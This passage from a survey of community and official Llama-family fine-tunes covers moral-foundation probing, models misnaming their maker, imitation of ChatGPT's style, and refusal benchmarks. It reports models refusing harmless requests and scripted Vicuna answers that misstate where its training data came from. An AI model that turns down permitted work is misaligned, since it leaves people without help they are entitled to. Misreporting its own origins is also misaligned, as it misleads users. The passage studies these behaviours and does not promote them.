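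Takemoto interprets the trend as moral judgment emerging with scale. Part of the trend may arise because larger models' answers depend more on the question's content. In Oh and Demberg's tests, Llama 3.1 70B gave the same answer in all 16 formats for 12.6% of scenarios, compared with 1.3% for Llama 3 8B and none for Llama-2-chat 7B. The 70B model's preference for saving humans over pets was also much more consistent than its preference by gender.

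Oh and Demberg go further and conclude that Llama 3 8B can't reliably distinguish any of the attributes, because its answers changed about half the time. This is a little harsh, since they counted an answer as changed unless all three prompts produced the same choice, and random answers would fail that test 75% of the time. Llama 3 8B failed it in 45% of the scenarios where only the number of characters differed, so number had some effect on its answers. Llama-2-chat 7B failed it in 73% of those scenarios, which is no better than guessing.

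### Moral foundations theory and its questionnaire

Dilemmas force a choice between lives, but most moral opinions concern smaller matters such as lying, disloyalty or disrespect. Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed, holds that these opinions rest on several separate concerns. The usual five are care (preventing suffering), fairness, loyalty to one's group, respect for authority, and sanctity (avoiding what seems degrading or impure). Care and fairness protect individuals, and the other three bind groups together. In surveys, conservatives tend to give the binding foundations more weight than liberals do. A rival theory holds that moral opinions have only one foundation, and that people condemn an act to the extent that they think it harms someone.

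The current questionnaire, the MFQ-2, has 36 statements, which respondents rate from 1 to 5 by how well each describes them. It splits fairness into equality and proportionality, and each foundation's score is the average rating of its statements. A tendency to give high ratings would raise every score, so the differences between a model's scores are more informative than the scores themselves.

Another method is to briefly describe someone breaking a moral rule and ask how wrong the act is. *Differences in the Moral Foundations* (2025) gave 116 of these vignettes to leading models and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans. Most models favored care and fairness over authority, loyalty and sanctity more than the Americans did. This pattern fits the left lean of chat models on political tests, but comparing finished chat models can't show which stage of training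 caused it.

### Llama 3.1 before and after instruction tuning

*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) examined the internals of seven base models and the official instruct version of each, rather than relying only on their answers. The models included Llama 3.1 at 8B and 70B and Mistral 7B v0.3.

As a model reads a text, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. Yu and colleagues gave each model about 200 short scenarios per foundation and calculated a direction for each one:

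direction for care = average activations for care scenarios − average activations for the comparison scenarios

They then had the models read Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation, and measured how far each post's activations pointed in each direction. If the activations for posts about care point further towards care than those for other posts, the model distinguishes care from other subjects.

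All seven base models distinguished all five foundations, though some of the separations were weak. Instruction tuning made care much more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and sanctity more distinct in Mistral 7B, but it made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. Llama 3.1 70B changed little on this measure.

Tuning also made the directions more consistent within the Llama models. In the 8B base model, moral posts wrongly scored below posts about ordinary social norms in 33% of layers, compared with 4% in the instruct version. For the 70B model, the figure fell from 25% to 3%.

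Yu and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates a model's moral structure and that later training selectively rewires it. Their evidence is strong for moral concepts but weaker for moral values. A model can recognise a post about sanctity without giving sanctity any weight in its own judgments, just as An and colleagues' base models could match a request to a safety policy before they had learned to refuse such requests.

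For answers, Yu and colleagues used the MFQ-2 to test whether the directions affect what a model says. They added a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model answered:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

Ratings for the matching foundation usually rose when α was positive and fell when it was negative, and the change was nearly linear in 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation. Steering along these directions also shifted the models' answers about political ideology, and the binding foundations were associated with conservatism, as they are in people. Moral and political scores may therefore partly measure the same thing, so a fine-tune that differs from its sibling on both tests may not have changed in two separate ways.

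The same push had a larger effect on the instruct version than on the base in Llama 3.1 8B (a slope of 1.42 against 0.41) and in Mistral 7B (2.62 against 0.13). In the Qwen models, the effect was two to four times smaller in the instruct versions than in the bases. One possible explanation for the Llama and Mistral results is that instruct models are better at answering questionnaires, so a change inside them shows up more clearly in their ratings. The Qwen results count against this, but Qwen2.5's base may already have been able to answer questionnaires because its pretraining data included text from earlier instruct models.

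These slopes measure how easily an outside push can change a model's ratings. They don't show whether Meta's own training gave loyalty more or less weight in Llama 3.1's answers. Comparing the two versions' ordinary questionnaire scores could show that.

Yu and colleagues included no community fine-tunes. Hermes 3 8B starts from the same base as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, so it should have inherited the same five directions. Its tuning might have strengthened care, as Meta's did, or weakened every foundation, as Alibaba's did in Qwen2.5 7B. Running the Reddit test on Hermes 3 and Meta's two versions would show which of these happened. Giving all three the MFQ-2 would show whether the change affects their answers.

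## ChatGPT's identity and style in Llama fine-tunes

When people asked early community chat models who had made them, many named OpenAI, which had trained neither the base model nor the fine-tune. These models had probably learned from ChatGPT's answers, some of which described ChatGPT. A fine-tune that learns ChatGPT's name and writing style might also learn its answers to moral and political questions, as the shared-teacher explanation supposes. But a model can learn any one of these without the others, so its use of ChatGPT's name is weak evidence that it also learned ChatGPT's values.

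### How a Llama model comes to name OpenAI

A base model has no fixed name, so fine-tuning does not have to override an earlier identity. Llama 2's pretraining data ends in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it is unlikely to include ChatGPT introducing itself.

The ShareGPT conversations supply an identity. In some of them, users asked ChatGPT what it was, and it replied that it was a language model trained by OpenAI. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of every token in an example answer, including "OpenAI". The loss does not distinguish answers that would suit any assistant from answers that are true only of ChatGPT.

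A small number of answers that name OpenAI can be enough to make a fine-tuned model do the same. If the data contain different answers to the same question, the loss is lowest when the model gives each answer a probability equal to its share of the answers to that question. Suppose that 100 conversations in a dataset of 100,000 include the question "Who are you?" and 90 of the answers name OpenAI. The probability of naming OpenAI that minimizes the loss is then 90%, not 0.09%, because the other 99,900 conversations don't answer that question.

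Stock phrases can lead a fine-tune to mention OpenAI even when nobody has asked who made it. ChatGPT often began refusals and replies to personal questions with "as an AI language model", and sometimes continued with "trained by OpenAI". The first phrase appears in answers on many subjects, so a fine-tune is trained on it more often than on OpenAI's name. Because a model chooses each token based on the ones before it, a fine-tune that starts an answer with the first phrase may go on to mention OpenAI.

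Newer base models may associate chat assistants with OpenAI before any fine-tuning. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) note that recent base models such as Llama and Mistral may have been trained on other models' output, and they treat OpenAI's older davinci-002 as cleaner in this respect. A fine-tune of a recent base model could therefore name OpenAI as its developer even if its fine-tuning data contained no ChatGPT answers.

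### How LMSYS gave Vicuna its own name

LMSYS dealt with the problem in two ways in FastChat, its public code for training and running Vicuna. One script deletes conversations that mention ChatGPT or OpenAI, and another generates new answers to questions about identity.

FastChat's *clean sharegpt* script searches every turn for "openai" or "chatgpt", ignoring case, and deletes the whole conversation if the user or the model used either word. This removes conversations in which the model says "I was trained by OpenAI", but also harmless ones, such as a programmer's question about OpenAI's software. The script misses "I am GPT-4" and "as an AI language model" because they contain neither word.

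The phrase "as an AI language model" still appeared in Vicuna's replies. In an issue listed on Ecosyste.ms' *Chatbot Arena* page, one user asked how to replace Vicuna's reply "I'm sorry, as an AI language model, I cannot". LMSYS has not released the filtered conversations, so outsiders can't count how many still contain the phrase.

The second script pairs every question in a list with every answer in a matching list. A 2023 version produces 910 short conversations.

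| Type of question | Example | Questions × answers | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | "Who are you?" | 9 × 5 | 45 |
| Maker | "Who created you?" | 7 × 7 | 49 |
| Suggested identity or origin | "Are you ChatGPT?" | 68 × 12 | 816 |

Every answer in the last row begins with "No" and names LMSYS as the developer. FastChat's sample training file, *dummy conversation*, also puts the identity question between a greeting and a goodbye, with the answer "You can call me Vicuna". Even if all 910 conversations went into the training data for Vicuna v1.5, they would make up less than 1% of it. By the reasoning above, that is more than enough, because few other conversations would contain competing answers.

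Some of the denials are misleading. The script has Vicuna answer no to "Are you finetuned on OpenAI data?", although Vicuna learned from answers written by OpenAI's model. It also has Vicuna deny that Meta trained it, which is true of the fine-tuning but not of the base model. A fine-tune can therefore state its name correctly and still misstate where its behaviour came from.

Other developers could reuse the script with little effort. SkyPilot's *hardcoded questions* adapts it for a Llama 2 fine-tune called SkyPilot-Vicuna. The script fills in its answers from three settings at the top of the file, which give the model's name, organisation and base model. The SkyPilot team also added 15 conversations that describe its cloud software, some of which include promises of "maximum cost savings".

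### Fine-tuning LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT

Style takes more examples to learn. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of ChatGPT's style and ability a smaller model picks up from ChatGPT's answers. At the time, several groups were reporting that their imitations nearly matched ChatGPT, and LMSYS put Vicuna at 90% of its quality.

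They fine-tuned three base models, GPT-2 at 1.5B and LLaMA at 7B and 13B, on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. As in Vicuna's training, only the model's side of each conversation counted towards the loss. The broad dataset combined three sources:

- about 50,000 ShareGPT conversations, left after removing duplicates and non-English text from 90,000
- about 27,000 ChatGPT answers from HC3, a public collection that pairs human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions
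- 10,000 examples from Discord servers where people used ChatGPT bots

They also built a narrow dataset for Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. They had ChatGPT write 6,000 question-and-answer pairs in the style of ten real ones.

About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as good as ChatGPT's or better. Adding imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings, but using a larger base model kept improving them. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

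The benchmark results were much less favorable. Training on the broad dataset did not improve scores on Natural Questions, MMLU or a programming test, and sometimes lowered them. The table shows the scores on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

| Base model | No imitation data | Broad dataset | Narrow dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The narrow dataset closed 36% of the gap to ChatGPT for the 7B model and 64% for the 13B model. The broad dataset widened the gap by about half for both models.

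Gudibande and colleagues conclude that the crowd workers were responding to style. In one example, ChatGPT and an imitation model both explain the difference between two machine-learning methods with an opening paragraph, a list and a summary, but the imitation's explanation is wrong throughout, while ChatGPT's is mostly right. The researchers also left programming questions out of the human ratings because crowd workers could not judge the answers reliably, so the ratings lacked one kind of prompt where a mistake might have been hard to hide.

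They tested the style explanation by comparing each model's answers with a ChatGPT answer to the same prompt. Since ChatGPT doesn't write the same answer twice, they also compared a second ChatGPT answer with the first, which gives a rough upper limit. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures as

share of gap closed = (150M score − LLaMA score) / (upper limit − LLaMA score)

| Similarity to ChatGPT's answer | LLaMA, no imitation | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | Second ChatGPT answer | Share of gap closed |
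|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% | 97% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% | 87% |
| Overlap in individual words | 19.5 | 40.4 | 42.5 | 49.2 | 77% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 94% |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% | 100% |

Most of the change had happened by 20 million tokens. The imitation models resembled ChatGPT more in tone, layout and length than in word choice, which depends more on the answer's subject.

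Part of the contrast between style and knowledge may come from the scoring. Natural Questions credits only exact matches with the expected answer. A model trained on chat might reply "The song was performed by Frank Sinatra" and get no credit, while one trained on the narrow dataset has learned to write "Frank Sinatra". Six thousand examples can't have taught LLaMA many of the facts in the test, so some of the gain probably came from learning the format. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the lower scores to a tension between conversational training and benchmark questions. But scores on the other two benchmarks did not improve either, and larger base models did better on all three, so the format is unlikely to account for the whole result.

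Their explanation is that a model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, and that a comparatively tiny amount of fine-tuning mainly affects how it uses that knowledge. They expected that catching up with ChatGPT would take either far more imitation data or a better base. Later developers have had both. Hermes 4's training data contains 19 billion tokens, more than 100 times as many as the largest dataset in the 2023 experiments. In January 2025, DeepSeek released versions of Llama and Qwen fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples generated with its reasoning model R1, and these did far better at competition mathematics than the models they started from. Many of the examples included long worked solutions, which most ShareGPT answers lack. It is therefore no longer safe to assume that distilled data passes on only style. The 2023 finding still describes models like the first Vicuna well, because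 they had a weaker base and learned from general conversation.

### Why some models misstate their identity

In 2023, users accused the Chinese company iFlytek of rebranding ChatGPT after its Spark model appeared to say that OpenAI had developed it. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, set out to learn how common such mistakes are and whether copying explains them. (They are a different group from the Li and colleagues who built BIG5-CHAT.)

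One study collected questions about identity from the internet and had a language model write variations, for a total of 77 questions. It questioned English-speaking companies' models mainly in Chinese and Chinese companies' models mainly in English, since a developer may have corrected the answers in only one language. Another language model checked the replies for six kinds of error, including a wrong name, a wrong maker and a link to another company's service. Seven of the 27 models (25.93%) misstated their identity. Naming the wrong maker was the most common error, at 63% of all cases. Spark made no errors by the time of the tests.

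The 25.93% is the share of models that misidentified themselves at least once, not the share of wrong answers. Testing stopped at a model's first error, so the figure doesn't distinguish models that rarely misidentify themselves from those that always do. If answers were independent, a model that misidentified itself 1% of the time would have about a 54% chance of failing at least once in 77 questions.

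None of the four Llama 2 fine-tunes in the sample showed identity confusion, compared with seven of the 23 other models. Li and colleagues infer that fine-tuning reduces identity confusion. But if each Llama model had the same 30% risk as the others, all four would pass about a quarter of the time. The sample also didn't include Vicuna or any other fine-tune known to have been trained mainly on ChatGPT's outputs. FastChat's scripts show that fine-tuning can teach a model the right name or the wrong one, depending on the data.

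To look for copying, Li and colleagues gave the models questions from HC3 and counted how often each part of speech, such as nouns and verbs, appeared in the replies. If p₁, p₂ and so on are one model's frequencies and q₁, q₂ and so on are another's, then

distance = √[ (p₁ − q₁)² + (p₂ − q₂)² + … ]

Two sizes of GPT-2 were only 0.9 apart, and other versions of the same model were also close. Models that misstated their identity wrote quite differently from the models they claimed to be. Li and colleagues conclude that these were separate models whose false claims were hallucinations, not signs of reuse or replication.

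This is fair evidence against the accusation that a company relabeled someone else's model, but it can't rule out distilled data. A model can learn to call itself ChatGPT from a few hundred examples, while its part-of-speech frequencies reflect all the text it learned from. A model trained on 5% ChatGPT answers and 95% other text could therefore call itself ChatGPT even if its overall writing style was nothing like ChatGPT's.

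The study also has no positive control, because its comparison pairs were versions of a single model rather than a known student and teacher. Vicuna and ChatGPT could have served as that control. If the test had placed Vicuna as far from ChatGPT as an unrelated model, a large distance would not be evidence against distillation. The results also varied with the questions used. DeepSeek and Yi-34B, which come from different companies, appeared similar on one set of HC3 questions and clearly different on another.

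Calling the mistake a hallucination doesn't explain where the name came from. A model that gives a false maker is likely to produce a name that its training data made probable. That data could be news articles about ChatGPT, web pages containing ChatGPT's answers, or answers a developer collected on purpose. iFlytek also attributed the mistake to its training data, which it said contained links to OpenAI's site.

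### Tracing a teacher through names and words

A larger and more recent survey, *who do llms self identify as*, published on the forum LessWrong, shows how much the pattern of wrong names matters. It asked 190 models eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages, five times each, for 320 answers per model. It used no system message and excluded hosting services that add hidden instructions, since those instructions might supply a name.

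About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. Across all models and languages, the rate was about 8%. The 60% figure is more than double the share in Li and colleagues' study, but the two are hard to compare because it comes from different models and several times as many answers per model.

Some models tended to misidentify themselves in the same way. When three versions of Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave a wrong name, it was a Claude model 95% to 100% of the time. The instruct versions of OLMo similarly tended to name ChatGPT. Another model, Perceptron Mk1, gave a wrong name in 88% of its answers, but it named more than a dozen different identities. Repeating one wrong name is better evidence of a particular teacher than giving many, because a model with no clear identity could produce any name that appeared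 in its training data.

Even when a model consistently gives the same name, it may not have learned that name through distillation. Claude sometimes identified itself as Qwen when asked in Chinese and as DeepSeek when asked in Russian. A more natural explanation seems to be that ordinary web text associates each language with the assistants people discuss in it. Qwen2.5 models often misidentified themselves in Korean, Russian and Spanish but never in Chinese, which suggests that Alibaba's identity training did not carry over to every language. A tester who asks only in English, where mistakes were rarest, could miss most of these errors.

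The survey also included direct questions about whether a model was ChatGPT, Claude or another named model, with three invented names to measure how readily models said yes to any name. Almost no model said it was Llama or Mistral, although for many of the fine-tunes one of those names would have correctly identified the base model. Identity questions are therefore better at detecting a famous assistant's identity than at identifying a model's actual base.

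Word habits are harder to remove than a name, but simple comparisons of wording are poor at identifying a model's teacher. *Who Taught You That?* (2025) took student models that had learned a task from a known teacher and tried to pick out that teacher from several candidates. It measured how similar each student's text was to each candidate's, both in the words used and in a numerical representation of meaning. The average AUC was about 0.52. AUC is the probability that a true match scores higher than a false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model, was also unreliable. For example, Gemma's perplexity on its own student's summaries was much higher than a simple theory of imitation would predict.

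These results further weaken Li and colleagues' inference. If text similarity can barely identify a known teacher, a lack of similarity can't show that there was no teacher. *Who Taught You That?* also considers syntactic patterns, which preserve the order of parts of speech and so contain more information than the frequencies used in the Spartacus study.

Chat models from different companies also resemble one another in style. Milička and colleagues gave models the first 500 words of human-written texts and had them continue in the same style. They compared the results with the original authors' continuations on six dimensions of style, built from 67 features of grammar and vocabulary. Some models imitated the authors closely, but most shifted in the same directions, for example towards dense, informational prose and away from a personal, conversational manner. A Llama fine-tune that writes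 like ChatGPT may therefore just have a style that chat models share. Gudibande and colleagues showed that training on ChatGPT's answers changed LLaMA's style, but they didn't compare this with training on another chat model's answers. Training on Claude's answers might have produced some of the same lists and summaries.

### Whether values come with the name and the style

It helps to separately measure each trait that a student model takes from its teacher. *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation* (2026) compares the two models' answers on meaning, length, wording and format, and checks whether the models refuse the same prompts. A judge also tries to pick out the teacher's answer from a pair, shown in both orders to offset any preference for the first answer. None of these scores directly measures opinions. For Llama models trained on ChatGPT's answers,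 the evidence on names, style and values is uneven.

| Possible inheritance | Closest evidence for Llama fine-tunes | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's name | FastChat's filter and its scripted denials | Shows that LMSYS guarded against it, but not how often it would have happened |
| ChatGPT's manner of writing | LLaMA before and after increasing amounts of ChatGPT data | Strong, with a direct comparison to ChatGPT |
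| ChatGPT's answers to value questions | Less toxic text after the same training | Weak, because declining to answer also lowers toxicity |

The toxicity test is the closest Gudibande and colleagues come to measuring values. Given opening lines that tend to draw out offensive text, the imitation models wrote less toxic continuations than the base model did. The researchers attribute this to the imitation models having picked up ChatGPT's habit of abstaining. The result does not show that the models acquired views on issues such as immigration or abortion, because a model can learn to abstain without learning any such views.

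The earlier evidence on values is mixed. In Liu and colleagues' study, student models acquired their teacher models' opinions, but Vicuna 7B's preferences on the moral dilemmas differed from GPT-3.5's.

The stock phrases make the question harder, because a tester can mistake them for values. Suppose a tester asks a fine-tune whether it is talkative, and it replies that, as an AI language model, it has no personality. If the tester records this as the middle option, ChatGPT's phrasing produces a score of 3 for extraversion. On a political question, the same phrase would look like neutrality. Two fine-tunes of the same base could then appear to differ in character because only one developer deleted the phrase from the training data.

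Gudibande and colleagues' design could be extended to values with few changes. A researcher would fine-tune one base model on increasing amounts of ChatGPT data, ask each version the same value questions in free text, and calculate what share of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT each version closes. They would count replies built around a stock phrase separately. If the remaining answers moved towards ChatGPT's as steadily as the lists and summaries did, the researcher could reasonably say that the fine-tunes had inherited values as well as style. Getting a usable starting score would be the difficult part, as in other comparisons with base models.

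## Refusal rates of official and community versions

Chat models learn to refuse from examples in their training data. When an example pairs a request with the reply "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", SFT makes this reply more probable for that request and similar ones. DPO can do the same if the chosen answer declines and the rejected one complies. Refusals should therefore be easier to trace to training data than opinions or personality traits, because researchers can search the data for them directly.

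### Refusals in public datasets

In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) studied what such examples contain. They started with a small set of refusals, searched public instruction and preference datasets for answers with a similar meaning, had a language model check the candidates, and repeated the search. People then sorted 8,650 examples into 16 categories, correcting labels GPT-4o had suggested.

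The categories fall into two groups. In a "should not" refusal, the model could do what the user wants but declines because the request is, say, illegal, sexual or a threat to someone's privacy. In a "cannot" refusal, the model lacks something it needs, such as the ability to produce images or the code for a program it was asked to fix. Most safety tests cover only "should not" refusals, but a chat model that declines to rate its own talkativeness on the grounds that it has no personality gives a "cannot" refusal.

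The similarity search found 884 refusals in a ShareGPT collection, 1,315 in OpenOrca and 120 in Alpaca. These are only the refusals the search found, and the datasets differ greatly in size, so the counts don't show which dataset has the highest share of refusals. The labels are also uncertain. When four people independently labelled 501 of the examples, all four agreed on a single category in only 27% of cases. Von Recum and colleagues deliberately picked unusual examples for this check, but they also found that many refusals give no reason, so annotators have to guess.

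Community fine-tunes do not always refuse less often than official models. The makers of Dolphin and of the "uncensored" versions of WizardLM left refusals out of their training data, but Vicuna's developers describe no such step. In *SafeLawBench* (2025), a test of legal and safety questions, Vicuna 7B v1.5 refused 721 questions, more than any other model tested, including official ones such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

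### Hermes 4 and Llama 3.1

Teknium and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of refusals between an official model and a community one. They tested the largest Hermes 4 and Meta's official model of the same size, which share the base Llama 3.1 405B. They ran each model five times on RefusalBench, the 166-prompt test described near the start, and averaged the scores. Higher scores mean fewer refusals, except in the three inverted categories, where refusals earn points.

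Hermes 4 can answer directly or first write out its reasoning. The table shows its scores in both modes, along with the scores of some other models.

| Base | Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Llama 3.1 405B (official) | 21.7 | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Hermes 4 405B | 43.2 | 57.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (apparently) | Cogito 405B | 12.1 | 15.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 14B (official) | 23.4 | 42.2 |
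| Qwen3 14B | Hermes 4 14B | 39.9 | 74.3 |

Without reasoning, Hermes 4 405B scored 21.5 points higher than Meta's model. The three inverted categories can't account for the whole gap, because they make up only about 9% of the score if the prompts are spread evenly over the test's 32 categories. In that case, Hermes 4 refused between 52% and 63% of the other prompts, and Meta's model refused between 76% and 86%. The gap is also unlikely to be due to chance, since its margin of error with 166 prompts is roughly 10 points either way. Repeating the same prompts five times does little to reduce that margin.

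Reasoning alone raised Hermes 4's score by 14 points, about two thirds of the gap between the two models. The weights are the same in both modes, so a tester has to report the mode along with the score. In the Qwen3 pair, Hermes 4 14B scored higher than the official model when both used the same mode, but the official model with reasoning (42.2) scored slightly higher than Hermes 4 without it (39.9).

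Cogito, made by the company Deep Cogito, is almost certainly a third model built on the same base, since only one Llama base has 405 billion weights. It scored lower than Meta's own model in both modes. Of the two fine-tunes not made by Meta, one therefore scored higher than the official version and the other scored lower.

Hermes 4's high score is consistent with its training data. The developers reused much of the Hermes 3 dataset, from which they had removed refusals. But they also added millions of new examples, and Hermes 4 never went through Meta's preference training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of removing refusals. Imitation of DeepSeek's R1, which wrote some of the reasoning examples, doesn't explain the high score, because a version of R1 scored only 16.7 on the same test. A fine-tune can learn from another model's answers without learning to refuse as often, perhaps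 because most of the requests in its training data gave that model no reason to refuse.

The developers of Hermes 4 also wrote the test. They chose its requests while building a model they wanted to be "neutrally-aligned", and may have unintentionally favoured the kinds of request on which their model differs most from others. An outside test would be a useful check. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), for example, measures how often a model fulfils 440 unsafe requests and has results for 56 models, but it came out before Hermes 4.

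The choice of requests can greatly affect a model's measured refusal rate. An unrelated test, also called *RefusalBench* (2026), uses prompts about biological research, many of them written to be legitimate. Meta's official Llama 3.3 70B refused fewer than 1% of the prompts, while Kimi K2.6 refused 94.9%. On Teknium and colleagues' prompts, however, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B looks very restrictive. The two Llama models differ in size and release, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the difference.

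### Changing only the safety answers

A controlled experiment avoids most of these problems. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) fine-tuned four base models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B) on safety examples that differed only in how the answer was written. They trained each model on 1,024 ordinary Alpaca examples and 256 harmful requests with safe answers.

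Each safe answer consists of a refusal, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that", and the reason for it, such as the danger to other people. Some models were trained on both parts, some on only the refusal and some on only the reason. A model trained only on reasons still doesn't help with a harmful request. When asked how to blow up a house, it replies that doing so is illegal and dangerous.

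Kim and Kim then measured two kinds of mistake, helping with a harmful request and refusing a harmless one that sounds harmful, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon. They used two test sets for each and counted a partial or overcautious answer to a harmless request as a failure to answer. Llama 3.3 70B judged the replies, and its judgments on the harmless requests agreed well with people's (a kappa of 0.81). Each cell in the table gives the results for both test sets.

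| Safety answers in training | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests answered | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal and reason | 2%, 2% | 39%, 41% | 1%, 0% | 49%, 55% |
| Refusal only | 3%, 2% | 48%, 44% | 5%, 1% | 56%, 53% |
| Reason only | 2%, 6% | 71%, 60% | 4%, 6% | 75%, 77% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 4%, 5% | 80%, 72% | 6%, 8% | 83%, 85% |
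| Official instruct model | 7%, 4% | 85%, 82% | 69%, 78% | 96%, 84% |

The models Kim and Kim trained all refused nearly every harmful request, but they differed greatly in how often they answered harmless ones. Removing the refusal sentence from 256 examples raised the Llama model's answer rate on harmless requests from about 40% to between 60% and 71%. It also slightly increased harmful answers on one of the two test sets. Gemma and Qwen showed the same pattern. Because the base model, requests and training settings stayed the same, this is much stronger evidence for an effect of training data than any comparison of released models.

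Increasing the number of refusal-only examples from 256 to 2,048 reduced the share of harmless requests that the Llama model answered from 48% to 16% on one test set and from 44% to 20% on the other. Increasing the number of reason-only examples hardly changed the share it answered. Whether more safety data makes a model overcautious therefore depends on the form of the data, so counting the refusals in a dataset is not enough to predict how a model trained on it will behave.

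Even a friendly fixed opening seems to contribute to the problem. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason-only safety answer, the Llama model answered only 44% and 46% of the harmless requests, not many more than with the apology. If a sentence appears only in safety answers, the model probably learns to produce it in response to certain words, and a cautious answer then follows. Using 15 different refusal sentences instead of one reduced the problem but did not remove it.

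One experiment tested the role of single words by adding the refusal sentence only to examples that contained a particular word, such as "shoot" or "money". The effect was clear for "shoot", where the Llama model answered 72% of harmless questions containing the word when its refusals were tied to it, and at least 88% when they were tied to another word or when there were none.

The evidence for "money" is weaker than Kim and Kim suggest. Tying refusals to the word lowered the share of questions answered from 60% to 36%, but tying them to any of the other four words lowered it to 42%. Only six points of the drop, or three questions out of 50, were specific to "money". Refusals can evidently spread to requests that share no keyword with the examples.

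Base models also showed the effect without any fine-tuning. Kim and Kim gave the base version of Llama 3.1 8B a prompt with five worked examples, three of them with safety answers. The model answered 81% and 84% of the harmless requests when the safety answers gave only reasons, but 52% and 65% when they also contained a refusal. With either kind of example, it answered no more than 6% of the harmful requests. This fits An and colleagues' earlier finding that a base model can match a request to a safety policy. The model seems to get much of its ability to recognise harmful requests from pretraining, and the examples determine how it responds to them.

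An official model can be less cautious than other fine-tunes of the same base model, as the last row of the table shows. Mistral AI's instruct model answered most of the harmful requests, while Kim and Kim's own Mistral fine-tunes refused nearly all of them. The official Llama model and the Llama fine-tunes were about equally strict with harmful requests, but the official model was more willing to answer harmless ones. The official Mistral model and the Mistral fine-tunes also differed clearly on harmless requests. A tester who used only harmful requests would therefore find a very large gap between the Mistral models but almost none between the Llama models.

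### The UGI leaderboard

Community users have their own ranking, the Uncensored General Intelligence (UGI) leaderboard on Hugging Face. Its maker, who goes by DontPlanToEnd, still updates it, and users have asked for tests of models as recent as Qwen3.6-27B. An earlier version had about 65 questions on five subjects that chat models often refuse to discuss, such as offensive jokes and uncomfortable statistics. The questions are secret so that nobody can train a model on them, but this also means that outsiders can't check whether the questions are fair or whether the maker scored the answers correctly.

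The main score rewards a model for knowing the answer and for being willing to give it. Roughly,

score = share of questions answered × share of those answers that are correct

A model scores 45% whether it answers 90% of the questions and gets half of those right, or answers half the questions and gets 90% of those right. In *Intelligent vs Uncensored*, a thread on the leaderboard's discussion page, a user called Animus777 asked whether a high-ranking model was smarter or just less censored. The leaderboard's maker acknowledged that the two are hard to separate, because nearly all the questions concern subjects that models tend to refuse.

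The leaderboard also scores willingness and intelligence separately, but this does not fully solve the problem. The maker explained in *Add a tab for the average score between UGI, W/10 and I/10* that both scores use subsets of the same questions. The intelligence score uses the questions whose results correlate most with model size. As a user objected in *Next Leaderboard Update Plans. Open to suggestions*, this assumes that bigger models are smarter.

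The same user worked out from the published values that the willingness score was based on only 11 questions, so a model with 10 out of 10 and one with 9.1 differed by a single question. That version also used a system message telling models to answer whatever the user asked, so a high score could mean that a model rarely refuses or that it obeys system messages well. The maker planned to test willingness both with and without the message.

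The scores mix knowledge with willingness to answer, but this is probably a smaller problem for fine-tunes of a single base than for the leaderboard as a whole. These models learned most of their facts from the same pretraining, so a large gap between their scores is more likely to come from willingness. It could also come from knowledge, since fine-tuning can lower a model's scores on factual questions, as it did for LLaMA models trained on ChatGPT's answers.

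### Refusals as missing answers

Refusals also affect the same models' personality, political and moral scores, because a declined item leaves no answer to score. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Llama-2-chat 7B declined up to 51.4% of the opinion questions, so a score for that model could have been based on only about 200 answers. The 70B version refused fewer than 10%, so scores for the two sizes would have been based on different sets of questions.

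Models refuse some topics more than others, so the questions they answer are not a random sample. Llama-2-chat 7B refused every question in the "moral scenarios" part of MMLU, so a scorer reading its written replies would learn nothing about its judgment on those questions. In *SafeLawBench*, Vicuna's refusals were concentrated in a few subjects, including national security and housing. A fine-tune that declines the most divisive questions and answers the mild ones will look moderate, even though its answers to the divisive ones might not have been.

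The possible error is easy to calculate. Suppose a model refuses a share r of yes/no questions and says yes to a share a of those it answers. If it had answered everything, its share of yes answers would lie between

(1 − r) × a and (1 − r) × a + r

If a version refuses 51.4% of the items and says yes to 60% of those it answers, its yes rate on the whole test could be anywhere from 29% to 81%, depending on how it would have answered the refused items. For another version that also says yes to 60% of the items it answers but refuses only 5%, the range is 57% to 62%. Both have a published score of 60%, but only the second version's score is informative about the whole test.

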